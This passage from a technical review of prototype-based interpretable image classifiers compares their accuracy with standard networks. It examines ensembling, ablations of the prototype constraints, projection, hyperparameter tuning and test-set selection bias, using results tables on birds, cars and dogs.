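| Cars | ProtoTree | 195 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Cars | ProtoPool | 195 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
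| Cars, cropped | ST-ProtoPNet | 1,960 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| Dogs, full | ProtoPNet | 10,800 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Dogs, full | Deformable ProtoPNet | 1,200 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| Dogs, full | ST-ProtoPNet | 10,800 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |

Going from one network to three adds 5.1 points for ProtoPNet on full CUB images and 0.2 to 4.6 points in the other rows. Much as the variance formula predicts, going from three to five adds at most 0.6 points in every case except ProtoTree on Cars.

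The smallest gain from ensembling is ST-ProtoPNet's on full CUB images. An ensemble can add little there because one network is far more accurate than the others. The best single network, which uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, reaches 88.0%, while the next best, which uses a DenseNet-161 pretrained on ImageNet, reaches 82.7%.

### The missing ensemble of standard networks

Most of the standard classifiers in these comparisons are single models. A fair test of the prototype layer would compare an ensemble of three prototype networks with an ensemble of three standard networks that have the same backbones and training. Otherwise, the comparison treats the benefit of ensembling, which any classifier could have, as an advantage of the prototype network.

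Neither Rymarczyk and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report an ensemble of standard networks in their paper or its supplement. The main texts of the ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoTree papers don't include one either. No reviewer asked for one in the three published conference reviews of Chen and colleagues' paper. An ensemble from another group would be only a partial substitute, because its training and image cropping might differ.

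Some ensembles of prototype networks are less accurate than a single standard network. Three ProtoPNets together reach 91.4% on Cars, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison a single standard ResNet-34, one of the ensemble's backbones, reaches 92.6% on cropped images. On Dogs, five ProtoPNets reach 84.1% and one standard ResNet-152 reaches 85.2%. Three TesNets do better, reaching 93.1% on full Cars images against 92.8% for one standard ResNet-152. The comparison is not exact, because the ResNet-152 had the benefit of cropped images.

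The published figures don't include an ensemble of standard networks, but its accuracy can be roughly estimated from them. On cropped CUB images, the three ProtoPNets have an average error rate of 20.9%, and combining them reduces it to 15.2%, a cut of 27%. Standard networks with the same backbones have an average error rate of 20.7%. If combining them cut their errors by the same proportion, they would reach 84.9% accuracy, almost the same as the combined ProtoPNets' 84.8%.

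The next table repeats this calculation for other three-network ensembles whose backbones and matching baselines are known. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the standard networks are more accurate. The single gap compares the average accuracies of the three networks. The last two columns are estimates.

| Prototype ensemble | Prototype average | Prototype ensemble accuracy | Standard average | Single gap | Estimated standard ensemble | Estimated ensemble gap |
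|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB cropped | 79.1 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 0.2 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| ProtoPNet, CUB full | 74.3 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 2.2 | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtoPNet, Cars | 88.6 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 2.4 | 93.2 | 1.8 |
| TesNet, CUB cropped | 83.0 | 86.2 | 79.6 | −3.4 | 83.4 | −2.8 |
| ST-ProtoPNet, Cars cropped | 91.8 | 93.8 | 91.0 | −0.8 | 93.2 | −0.6 |

On this estimate, ensembles leave the matched gap roughly unchanged. ProtoPNet would still trail on full birds and on cars. TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet would still lead, as they already did as single networks, so their leads do not depend on unfairly comparing three networks with one.

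The estimate assumes that standard networks' mistakes overlap about as much as prototype networks' mistakes do. If training with prototypes makes the mistakes more varied, a standard ensemble would gain less than estimated. But every ensemble in the table includes VGG-19, which has the lowest baseline accuracy of the backbones used here. Someone building a standard ensemble for accuracy would probably replace it with a stronger backbone, which would make the ensemble more accurate.

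### The longer scoring sheet

An ensemble's explanation takes the same form as a single network's but is harder to read. With one ProtoPNet, a user has ten prototypes to check to see why the woodpecker was classified as red-bellied, or 20 to also see why the red-cockaded woodpecker scored lower. With three networks, the user has 30 or 60 to check, and the whole model grows from 2,000 prototypes to 6,000. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper thought that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something, so even a single network may give them too many to check.

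The entries in an ensemble's longer explanation are also harder to compare. Each network has its own feature space, and training does not ensure that a similarity of 5 means the same in each. Several prototypes may show the same part of the bird, and a user would have to work out whether they add new evidence.

The defence is even weaker for ProtoTree. To understand a decision by a single tree, the user follows one path of at most nine prototypes. When five trees are averaged, the user has to follow five paths, with up to 45 prototypes in total. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the extra accuracy comes "at the cost of explanation size", and they rate the ensembles as less interpretable than the single tree. Rymarczyk and colleagues recommend an ensemble of ProtoPools or TesNets only to users who prefer accuracy "at the expense of interpretability".

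How much this matters depends on the size of the original network. Five ProtoTrees have 1,008 prototypes in total and five ProtoPools have 1,010, about half as many as a single ProtoPNet. Both ensembles are more accurate on CUB than three ProtoPNets. Rymarczyk and colleagues once overstate ProtoPool's advantage in size, saying that the TesNet ensemble has five networks and 17 times as many prototypes as three ProtoPools. The TesNet paper describes three networks, which makes the ratio about ten.

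### Ensembles in recent work

Recent evidence relies less on ensembles. The 2026 comparisons for OPAL and ProtoQuant report close matches in accuracy between a single prototype network and a single standard network with the same backbone. Schlinge and colleagues average the accuracies of four separate runs rather than combining the networks' predictions. Improving the single network can also raise accuracy. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), better tuning and an angle-based similarity measure were enough to give the original ProtoPNet record accuracy among prototype networks on CUB with several backbones. These papers are too few to show that ensembles have fallen out of use.

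## Which parts of the prototype constraint cost accuracy

Ensembling leaves the matched gap roughly unchanged, so its causes must lie in the individual networks. A prototype network differs from a standard one in several ways, and comparing two finished networks cannot show which of these differences reduce accuracy. Ablations, in which researchers add or remove parts of a network one at a time, provide better evidence.

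### The maximum over positions

A standard network averages each feature over the 49 positions, while a prototype network keeps only the largest value. Suppose a feature for barred plumage has the value 0.3 at 20 positions in one photograph and at a single position in another, and 0 elsewhere. The averages are 0.122 and 0.006, but the maximum is 0.3 in both. The maximum therefore loses evidence that is weak at each position but covers much of the bird. The backbone also has less to learn from, because each training image adjusts a feature only at the position with the largest value.

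As part of their ablation of OPAL, Carretero and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by replacing average pooling with max pooling in a standard ConvNeXt-Tiny and changing nothing else. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on Cars, 4.6 on CUB, 2.2 on Flowers, 2.1 on Pets and 1.2 on Dogs. Some of the drop may come from the switch itself, because the backbone had learned its features on ImageNet with average pooling. Even so, the drop on Cars is almost three times ProtoPNet's largest matched gap on that dataset, so other parts of a prototype network must be able to offset the loss from max pooling.

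Keeping one position also discards less information than it seems to. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated how much of the photograph each feature vector depends on. In most backbones used by earlier prototype networks, each vector depends on the whole photograph, so the one that is kept can still carry information about the whole bird. Their own network, PixPNet, takes its features from earlier layers so that each vector depends on less of the image. With VGG-16, vectors that depend on 52.5% of the image on average give 79.8% accuracy on full CUB images, and vectors that depend on 15.7% give 76.4%. The 3.4-point difference includes the effect of using fewer layers, so the smaller view alone probably lowers accuracy by less.

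### Class-specific prototypes

In a standard network, every class can use every feature. ProtoPNet instead gives each class its own ten prototypes. If a prototype of one woodpecker species also matches a second species, the separation loss and the negative weight between that prototype and the second species both increase the training loss. A red crown shared by two species is therefore a poor prototype for either, even though it would rule out the other 198 species.

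Networks that share prototypes between classes show that assigning each prototype to a single class is unnecessary, but they don't establish that doing so lowers accuracy. ProtoTree is 3 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on CUB with about a tenth as many prototypes. However, Nauta and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist for ProtoTree and compared it with a ProtoPNet on ResNet-34. ProtoPool, which uses ResNet-34 like ProtoPNet, is 1.1 points more accurate on CUB in published results, but it was almost 3 points less accurate when Schlinge and colleagues retrained both.

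Researchers also disagree about where sharing prototypes between classes should help. Nauta and colleagues suspect that car models have fewer parts in common than bird species, which would make sharing less useful for cars. Schlinge and colleagues concluded the opposite from ProtoPool's better result on cars. This disagreement makes it hard to attribute much of the accuracy gap to class-specific prototypes.

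### Restricted class weights

The last layer of a standard network can count a feature for or against any class. ProtoPNet starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between the prototype and every other class. It later drives the negative weights toward zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations that identify a bird by what it does not resemble.

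Without negative weights, a network cannot lower a class's score when it detects a part that members of that class never have. Softmax partly compensates, because raising one class's score lowers the probability of all the others. The restriction matters mainly when a part rules out one class without being evidence for any other particular class.

Carmichael and colleagues removed the learned class weights altogether. Their PixPNet scores each class by the unweighted sum of the similarities to its ten prototypes. With VGG-19, it reaches 80.1% on full CUB images, against 72.7% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone. The two networks also differ in their similarity measure and data augmentation, so the unweighted sum may not have caused the gain. But PixPNet would be unlikely to score 7 points higher if removing the class weights had greatly reduced accuracy.

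### Clustering and separation losses

ProtoPNet's training objective has two extra terms, a clustering loss and a separation loss. For each training image, the clustering loss is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the correct class. The separation loss is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any patch and any prototype of the other classes.

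Both terms reward an orderly feature space, which doesn't guarantee correct classification. *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) For Explainable Image Classification Via Prototypes* (2024) criticizes the clustering loss for acting on only one patch-prototype pair at a time. If five patches lie at squared distances of 0.010, 0.018, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 from their prototypes, the loss pulls only the first closer, even though the other four may show equally useful parts. EPPNet averages over several pairs instead.

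Removing the separation loss slightly raised accuracy in two networks, though neither closely resembles ProtoPNet. In *Engram Memory Network* (2026), an image classifier that retrieves its prototypes from a memory, removing only this loss raised accuracy to 97.37%, which the paper describes as a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. *This Reads Like That* (2023), a prototype network for text, classified movie reviews slightly more accurately without the loss, at 83.37%.

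The evidence on birds and cars is indirect. ProtoTree and OPAL use neither loss, and Carmichael and colleagues set the weight of both to zero in PixPNet, whose best version reaches 81.8% on full CUB images. So a prototype network can be reasonably accurate without these losses. They may help mainly by keeping prototypes near real image patches, which makes projection less disruptive.

### A guarantee for projection

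Before projection, a prototype can lie anywhere in the feature space, for instance at the center of a cluster of similar heads. Projection moves it to the feature vector of one head in one photograph. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) explains that this move can increase the classification loss that training had just reduced.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives conditions under which the move cannot change a prediction. Take an image that the network classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before projection, a its position afterward, and z the image's nearest feature vector to b. The theorem assumes the following:

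- The same vector z is nearest to the prototype before and after projection.
- For some δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- Every prototype of another class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ), and ε is the small constant in the similarity function.
- Every class has m' prototypes, each with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

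In words, no prototype may move far compared with its distance from the image. Projection can then lower the logit of the correct class by at most

Δmax = m' log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and raise the logit of any other class by at most the same amount. If the top two logits differ by at least 2Δmax, the prediction stays the same.

With ten prototypes per class, the required lead hardly depends on δ. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) equals 2 + δ − δ², which is 2 at both ends of the range and peaks at 2.25 when δ is 0.5. Its natural logarithm lies between 0.693 and 0.811, so Δmax lies between 6.9 and 8.1, and the top two logits must differ by about 13.9 to 16.2. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the correct species leads by 15.85 points. The theorem does not strictly apply to that network, which has learned weights, but even a lead this large may fall short of the threshold.

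The theorem's bound is loose when prototypes barely move. As δ approaches zero, the movement allowed by the conditions shrinks to zero, but the required lead is still 13.9. The similarity function gives a tighter bound. If the squared distance between a prototype and the image grows by a factor of at most 1+δ, the similarity falls by at most log(1+δ). Similarity to a prototype of another class can likewise rise by at most 2 log(1/(1−θ)). With δ at 0.1 and ten prototypes, the correct logit can fall by 0.95 and another class's logit can rise by 1.00, so a lead of about 2 points is enough, compared with 14.7 in the theorem.

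The conditions are a more serious limitation than the size of the bound. Together, the two conditions on the correct class never allow one of its prototypes to move by more than about 0.17. They are strictest for the best matches, since a prototype very close to the image may hardly move at all. The last condition fails the first time ProtoPNet projects its prototypes, because the weights for other classes are then −0.5. The theorem makes it plausible that small moves are harmless, but the size of the loss in a real network has to be measured.

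### Measured losses at projection

Nauta and colleagues recorded ProtoTree's accuracy immediately before and after this step. Peng, He and Chen (2025) trained ProtoPNet and their own network, ProtoSolo, with and without it. ProtoSolo scores each class by its single best-matching prototype and compares whole feature maps, each showing one feature at all 49 positions. The table gives accuracies in percent and the mean distance from an unprojected prototype to its nearest match in the training images.

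| Network | Dataset | Distance | Without projection | With projection | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | CUB | 0.0020 | 82.192 | 82.199 | −0.007 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 0.0005 | 86.576 | 86.576 | 0.000 |
| ProtoSolo | CUB | 0.01 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 0.1 |
| ProtoSolo | Cars | 0.01 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 1.36 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.6 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 1.16 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 3.8 |

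ProtoTree loses no accuracy when its prototypes are replaced with real image patches. On CUB it gains slightly, by about two more correctly classified images across all five training runs combined. The replacement changes little because the prototypes already lie almost exactly on real patches. An image takes the right-hand branch with probability e^(−d), where d is its distance to the prototype, so the tree can send it there with near certainty only if d is close to zero. Training therefore moves the prototypes onto patches without a separate loss term.

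ProtoPNet's loss of 3.8 points on Cars is the largest in the table and the least reliable. Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-50, but their two ProtoPNet results with projection, 79.2% and 86.1%, equal the ones that Nauta and colleagues list for ResNet-34. If Peng and colleagues took these results from earlier publications, the 3.8 points also include the effect of changing the backbone. The ablation in the same paper raises further doubt, since a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class reaches 87.7% on Cars, compared with the 86.1% given for ten. Projection could lower accuracy on Cars by much less than 3.8 points.

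Peng and colleagues argue that one can leave out projection because unprojected prototypes stay close to real image features. This is convincing for ProtoSolo, where the distance is 0.01, but less so for ProtoPNet, where it is 1.36. At that distance, ProtoPNet's similarity function gives a score of only 0.4, compared with 9.2 for an exact match, so the training patch that a user sees would poorly match the prototype it is meant to illustrate. Distances this large are also far outside the conditions of Theorem 2.1.

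The loss can also depend on when projection happens. *This Looks Better than That* notes that projection may lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles later. Its training procedure therefore checks accuracy just before and just after each projection, and stops only when neither has improved for three projections in a row. ProtoPNet can also recover accuracy by retraining its last layer after each projection.

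Some designers avoid the loss of accuracy from projection by leaving that step out. Carmichael and colleagues list four such networks, including ProtoPFormer, and say that the usual justification is higher accuracy. Schlinge and colleagues explain that PIP-Net needs no projection because its alignment loss already ties prototypes to consistent image parts. In networks that do use projection, it lowers accuracy by between zero and 0.6 points according to the more reliable measurements, which is too little to explain gaps of several points.

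### How OPAL combines its constraints

OPAL drops projection but strictly enforces several of the other constraints. Its steps are easiest to follow for the 200 bird species, with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and five prototypes per class.

1. The backbone produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors with 768 entries each. A 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position, turns them into vectors with 1,000 entries, or channels. Each species owns five channels.

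2. The channels compete at each position. OPAL applies softmax across the 1,000 channels, so their values at that position are positive and add up to 1. If one channel has a value near 1, all others must be near zero there.

3. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each channel and the position where it occurs. That position is the image region that OPAL shows to the user as evidence.

4. OPAL divides the resulting 1,000 values by their overall length, which gives a vector z of length 1.

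5. Each class c has a fixed anchor a_c, also of length 1, with the value 1/√5 (about 0.447) in the five channels of that class and zero elsewhere. The logit is the negative distance −‖z − a_c‖, and OPAL predicts the class with the nearest anchor.

OPAL's prototypes are the 1,000 directions that each correspond to a single channel. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The prototypes stay fixed during training, which changes only the backbone and the 1×1 convolution so that images of a species point toward its anchor.

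Evidence from several parts of the bird brings z closer to the correct species' anchor. If all five of that species' channels respond equally and no others respond, z equals the anchor and the distance is 0. If only one of the five responds, the distance is 1.05, and the distance to the other species' anchors is 1.41. Channels compete at each position, so five strong responses must come from five different places.

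Every vector has length 1, so the nearest anchor is the one with the largest inner product z·a_c, which is the sum of the class's five channels divided by √5. PixPNet uses the same sum without the scaling. OPAL's class weights are therefore class-specific, non-negative and sparse, and they don't have to be learned.

### The ablation of OPAL

Carretero and colleagues trained partial versions of OPAL on a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone. Versions without max pooling use average pooling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

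| Parts added to the baseline | CUB | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Max pooling | 79.6 | 75.7 | 88.9 | 84.1 | 93.4 |
| Competition | 57.4 | 48.9 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| Max pooling and competition | 54.6 | 31.9 | 86.2 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| 1×1 layer | 82.3 | 86.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 96.3 |
| 1×1 layer and max pooling | 77.1 | 73.5 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 94.2 |
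| 1×1 layer and competition | 73.7 | 70.5 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 95.0 |
| 1×1 layer and anchors | 85.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 85.8 | 96.3 |
| 1×1 layer, anchors and max pooling | 82.0 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 94.0 |
| 1×1 layer, anchors and competition | 84.0 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| All four (OPAL) | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

How much max pooling lowers accuracy on Cars depends almost entirely on the network's other components. The drop is 12.1 points in the baseline, 12.8 with the 1×1 layer, 5.1 with the anchors, and 0.1 with both anchors and competition. The effect of competition varies even more. It lowers accuracy by 38.9 points when added to the baseline but raises it by 4.8 when added to a network that already has the 1×1 layer, anchors and max pooling. A single constraint can therefore lower accuracy a great deal even when a combination that includes it does not.

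The worst result, 31.9% on Cars, comes from max pooling and competition without the 1×1 layer or the anchors. The full network is 58.4 points better. Part of that gain comes from the 1×1 layer, which alone raises the accuracy of the network with competition from 48.9% to 70.5%. Carretero and colleagues did not test the 1×1 layer with both max pooling and competition but without anchors, so we don't know how much the anchors add to that combination.

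Losses of this size probably reflect failed training more than missing information. Softmax across channels discards only one number per position, the overall level of the features, because adding the same constant to every channel doesn't change the output. But it also makes the values small. The 768 channels sum to 1, so they average about 0.001, and a linear classifier needs large weights to use them. A short training run with a fixed learning rate may never reach weights that large. OPAL removes this problem by rescaling z to length 1.

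Fixed anchors are the only part that improves accuracy almost everywhere. They add 4.07 points on average across the three pairs of versions that differ only in whether they use them. This is perhaps the best evidence that class-specific prototypes and fixed, non-negative weights do not have to lower accuracy. Once a model has the 1×1 layer and anchors, adding both max pooling and competition changes accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.1 points on the five datasets.

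Accuracy alone would not justify all four parts, because some partial versions beat the full network on particular datasets. On Dogs, the version without competition reaches 87.2%, against 86.9% for OPAL, but its five prototypes mostly point to the same place. Carretero and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0% when all prototypes of a class peak at different positions and 100% when they all peak at one. The score on Dogs is 93.6% without competition and 4.9% with it. On CUB, removing both competition and max pooling lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the share of prototypes that consistently mark the same body part falls from 50.5% to 40.3%.

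The design is also sensitive to its last step. When Carretero and colleagues replaced the ordinary distance to the anchor with the Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest difference in any channel, accuracy on Cars fell from 90.3% to 46.9%. The prototypes and the competition were unchanged, but the score no longer combined the evidence from all five channels.

### Constraints as regularization

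OPAL is more accurate than its baseline on most datasets even though it is more restricted. One explanation is regularization, which is anything in a model or its training that makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training images. Restricting a model usually increases the errors that come from being unable to express the right rule, but it can also reduce the errors that come from having too few examples to find that rule. The second effect may be larger on a small dataset.

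CUB is small in this sense. Carretero and colleagues set aside a fifth of its training images for validation, which left about 24 per species. The linear layer on a ConvNeXt-Tiny has 769 parameters for each species, enough that many settings classify all the training images correctly. Some of them rely on coincidences, such as a type of branch that appears behind the bird in most photographs of one species.

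With five channels per class, the OPAL head has about five times as many parameters as the linear layer (769,000 against 153,800 on CUB), so any regularization must come from the fixed geometry. One likely mechanism is that the head requires several pieces of evidence. A suspicious branch that activates a single channel brings the image only part of the way to the anchor, whereas a linear layer can give one feature an arbitrarily large weight.

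The limited range of the logits may also help. A standard network can keep lowering its training loss by making its weights larger, even after it classifies every training image correctly. OPAL cannot do this because its logits always lie between −1.41 and 0. With 200 classes, even a perfect match gets a probability of only 2%, so OPAL can reduce its loss only by bringing images closer to their anchors.

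The results for larger backbones partly support this explanation. From ConvNeXt-Tiny to ConvNeXt-Base, the baseline's accuracy on Cars falls from 87.8% to 82.1%, as one would expect if the larger network overfits, while OPAL's rises from 90.3% to 91.4%. On CUB, the baseline falls by 2.1 points and OPAL gains 0.7. On ImageNet, which has far more images per class, OPAL's lead turns into a deficit of 0.6 points.

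Other results fit this explanation less well. The ResNet and EfficientNet baselines become more accurate on CUB as they grow, so larger models do not generally overfit there. Flowers has the fewest training images per class of the five datasets, yet OPAL's average gain is smallest there, at 0.4 points. High baseline accuracy on Flowers leaves less room for improvement, but OPAL also removes a smaller share of the errors, about 7% on Flowers compared with 21% on CUB and 37% on Cars.

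The baselines may also have needed better training. All networks in the comparison used the same learning rate and number of epochs, and ordinary measures against overfitting might have helped the standard ones just as much. Janusz and colleagues report 92.4% on Cars for a standard ConvNeXt-Tiny, 2.1 points more than OPAL reaches with the same backbone. Fixed anchors may therefore be a good substitute for careful tuning, rather than a way to reach accuracy that a standard network cannot.

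## How tuning, pretraining and the choice of baseline change the gap

The measured gap depends on how well researchers trained both networks, as well as on their architecture. With ResNet-34 on cropped bird images, Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the two loss terms that place ST-ProtoPNet's prototypes near the class boundaries or far from them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% at a weight of 0 to 83.5% at a weight of 1, then fell to 81.8% at a weight of 10. Struski and colleagues list 82.4% for a standard ResNet-34 on these images, so this weight alone can determine whether ST-ProtoPNet scores above or below the standard network.

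### Tuning the original ProtoPNet

*This Looks Better than That* tests how much of the progress since ProtoPNet comes from better training. It introduces ProtoPNeXt, a software framework in which researchers can exchange the backbone, the prototype layer and the last layer independently. The ProtoPNeXt team used it to compare three variants:

- the original ProtoPNet, which computes similarity from Euclidean distance
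- the same network with cosine similarity
- a network with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes, whose pieces can shift position

The team built each variant on six backbones and trained it on full CUB images. They chose the settings with a Bayesian optimizer, which fits a fast statistical model to the results of earlier runs and uses it to pick the settings for the next run. The settings included the number of prototypes per class (1 to 16), the number of extra convolutional layers, the learning rates, and the weights of the clustering and separation losses. The optimizer searched for the settings with the highest accuracy on a validation set, made up of 10% of the training images. Each search trained four models in parallel for three days, or 12 computational days.

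### Cosine and Euclidean similarity

The cosine similarity between a feature vector z and a prototype p is

z·p / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

It depends only on the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, however long they are. Squared Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths, because

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 z·p

The two measures can therefore rank patches differently. For example, a prototype might be at (0.3, 0.1), with one patch at (0.9, 0.3) and another at (0.1, 0.3). The first patch has the same mix of features as the prototype, only three times as strong, so its cosine similarity is 1, compared with 0.6 for the second patch. But the squared distances are 0.40 for the first patch and 0.08 for the second, so ProtoPNet's similarity function gives the second patch the higher score, 2.60 compared with 1.25.

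Carmichael and colleagues used cosine distance in PixPNet because they found that with Euclidean distance, the size of the feature values always dominated the similarity scores.

In the ProtoPNeXt searches, cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than Euclidean similarity on all six backbones, both for the best model and for the typical one. Cosine models with the optimizer's first settings were more accurate than the best Euclidean model from an entire search. Tuning alone therefore could not make up for the original similarity measure, at least within this budget. *This Looks Better than That* concludes that cosine similarity may account for much of the advantage of TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet over ProtoPNet. Changing the similarity measure is still an improvement in design, but a much simpler one than the new kinds of prototype those networks are known for.

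### Accuracy after tuning

The paper's main results table appears to have its DenseNet and VGG headings swapped. It lists ProtoPNeXt's 80.9% under VGG-19 and 75.9% under DenseNet-161, but a second table gives 80.9% for DenseNet-161 and 75.9% for VGG-19. The second table is almost certainly right. With the headings swapped back, the main table's ProtoPNet figures are within half a point of those that Chen and colleagues reported for full images.

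The table below uses the corrected headings. "Tuned" means ProtoPNet with cosine similarity and ordinary, rigid prototypes. The team chose one tuned model by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. The last column is the baseline's accuracy minus that of the model chosen by validation accuracy.

| Backbone | Baseline | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | Tuned, chosen on validation | Tuned, chosen on test | Gap |
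|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 74.7 | −3.3 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 74.9 | −2.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.0 | −7.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 2.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 | −0.7 |

Most earlier papers used no validation set, so their results are best compared with those of the models chosen on test images. On average, those models are 4.1 points more accurate than the published ProtoPNet, while Deformable ProtoPNet is 4.9 points more accurate. Cosine similarity and tuning can therefore produce most of Deformable ProtoPNet's gain without deformable prototypes.

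The team's own deformable networks support this conclusion. When both types were tuned with the same budget and selected using the validation images, the deformable networks were about half a point less accurate on average than the rigid ones. They may have needed a larger budget, since they have more settings and took longer to reach their best accuracy. Their accuracy also fell slightly less between the validation and test images, by 0.9 points compared with 1.3 for the rigid networks.

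*This Looks Better than That* describes 87.0% as the highest accuracy of any prototype network on full CUB images. The comparison leaves out ST-ProtoPNet, for which Wang and colleagues had already reported 88.0% with ResNet-50. The results still show that a tuned version of the 2019 design comes close to its successors.

The team repeated the experiment on Stanford Dogs with half the tuning time. The original ProtoPNet trails the listed baselines by 6.8 points with DenseNet-161 and 3.7 with VGG-19. The tuned networks with rigid prototypes reach 85.4% and 78.8%, which is 1.3 and 1.5 points above the same baselines. Much of ProtoPNet's large accuracy gap on dogs may therefore come from its similarity measure and settings rather than from comparing images with prototypes.

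But the search did not find the best way to train these networks. PixPNet reaches 80.1% on full CUB images with VGG-19, 6 points more than the tuned ProtoPNet, although both use cosine similarity and a validation set. PixPNet has a simpler last layer and training objective, and it also uses different augmentation. Carmichael and colleagues enlarged the training photographs and cut random crops from them, while the ProtoPNeXt team used only rotations, distortions, shears and flips, which the optimizer could not change. If augmentation explains even part of the difference, the standard VGG-19 in the table, at 71.3%, could probably be improved too.

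### Tuning for accuracy and prototype quality together

The ProtoPNeXt team also ran searches that rewarded good prototypes. In these, the optimizer maximized accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, which is the average of three measures:

- consistency, which is high if a prototype keeps matching the same body part
- stability, which is high if random noise in the image does not change the match
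- sparsity, which is high if the network has few prototypes

For prototypes that cover a single position, the sparsity formula reduces to the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. A network with one prototype per class scores 1, and a network with ten per class, like ProtoPNet, scores 0.1.

The table compares the models with the highest accuracy on validation images from each type of search. The prototype score ranges from 0 to 100.

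| Prototypes | Backbone | Accuracy, accuracy-only search | Accuracy, joint search | Change | Prototype score, accuracy-only search | Prototype score, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | DenseNet-161 | 80.7 | 79.2 | −1.5 | 60.0 | 73.6 |
| Rigid | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 86.2 | −0.2 | 67.6 | 81.4 |
| Rigid | VGG-19 | 74.1 | 73.5 | −0.6 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Deformable | DenseNet-161 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
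| Deformable | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 84.8 | −0.7 | 39.6 | 49.6 |
| Deformable | VGG-19 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 17.9 | 33.8 |

The prototype score rose in every case, while accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points (−0.2 on average). The rigid ResNet-50 model from the joint search has 253 prototypes for all 200 species, about an eighth as many as the original ProtoPNet.

The changes in accuracy are small partly because the team picked the most accurate model from each joint search. When they instead picked the rigid model with the highest product of accuracy and prototype score, the prototype scores rose to between 85.6 and 87.8. Accuracy was then 77.9% with DenseNet-161, 83.8% with ResNet-50 and 69.8% with VGG-19, 2.6 to 4.3 points below the models from the accuracy-only searches. So better settings can improve the prototypes up to a point with almost no loss of accuracy, but improving them further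 lowers accuracy.

The prototype score is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. The team notes that it leaves out other desirable qualities and that weighting its three parts equally may not suit every task.

### Choosing a model on the test images

Researchers normally use validation images to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, and then use the test images only once. If they choose the model with the highest test accuracy instead, they partly select for luck. Suppose ten networks each classify 80% of all bird photographs correctly and make independent errors on the CUB test set. The best of the ten would then score about 80.8% on average, and the best of a hundred about 81.3%. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller.

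Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet has no validation set and uses test accuracy during training. The code measures test accuracy before and after each projection step. If the accuracy is above 70%, it saves the network with the accuracy in the file name. They also say that test accuracy influenced when training stopped. None of the published code for the later image classifiers they reviewed uses a validation set either, in part because some of it builds on ProtoPNet's code. They came close to ProtoPNet's published accuracies with the original code but could not reproduce them.

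The ProtoPNeXt results give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Across the 12 searches with cosine similarity, the model with the best test accuracy scored between 0.2 and 2.1 points higher than the one with the best validation accuracy, or 1.1 points on average. Only part of this difference is bias. The validation set has only about 600 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the optimizer may sometimes have chosen a model that really was worse.

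A one-point difference can change some conclusions. With DenseNet-121, the tuned ProtoPNet trails the baseline by 2.7 points when selected on validation images, but by only 0.6 when selected on test images. Selecting both networks on test images cancels some of the bias, but prototype networks probably benefit more because they usually have more settings to try and projection gives them additional versions to choose from.

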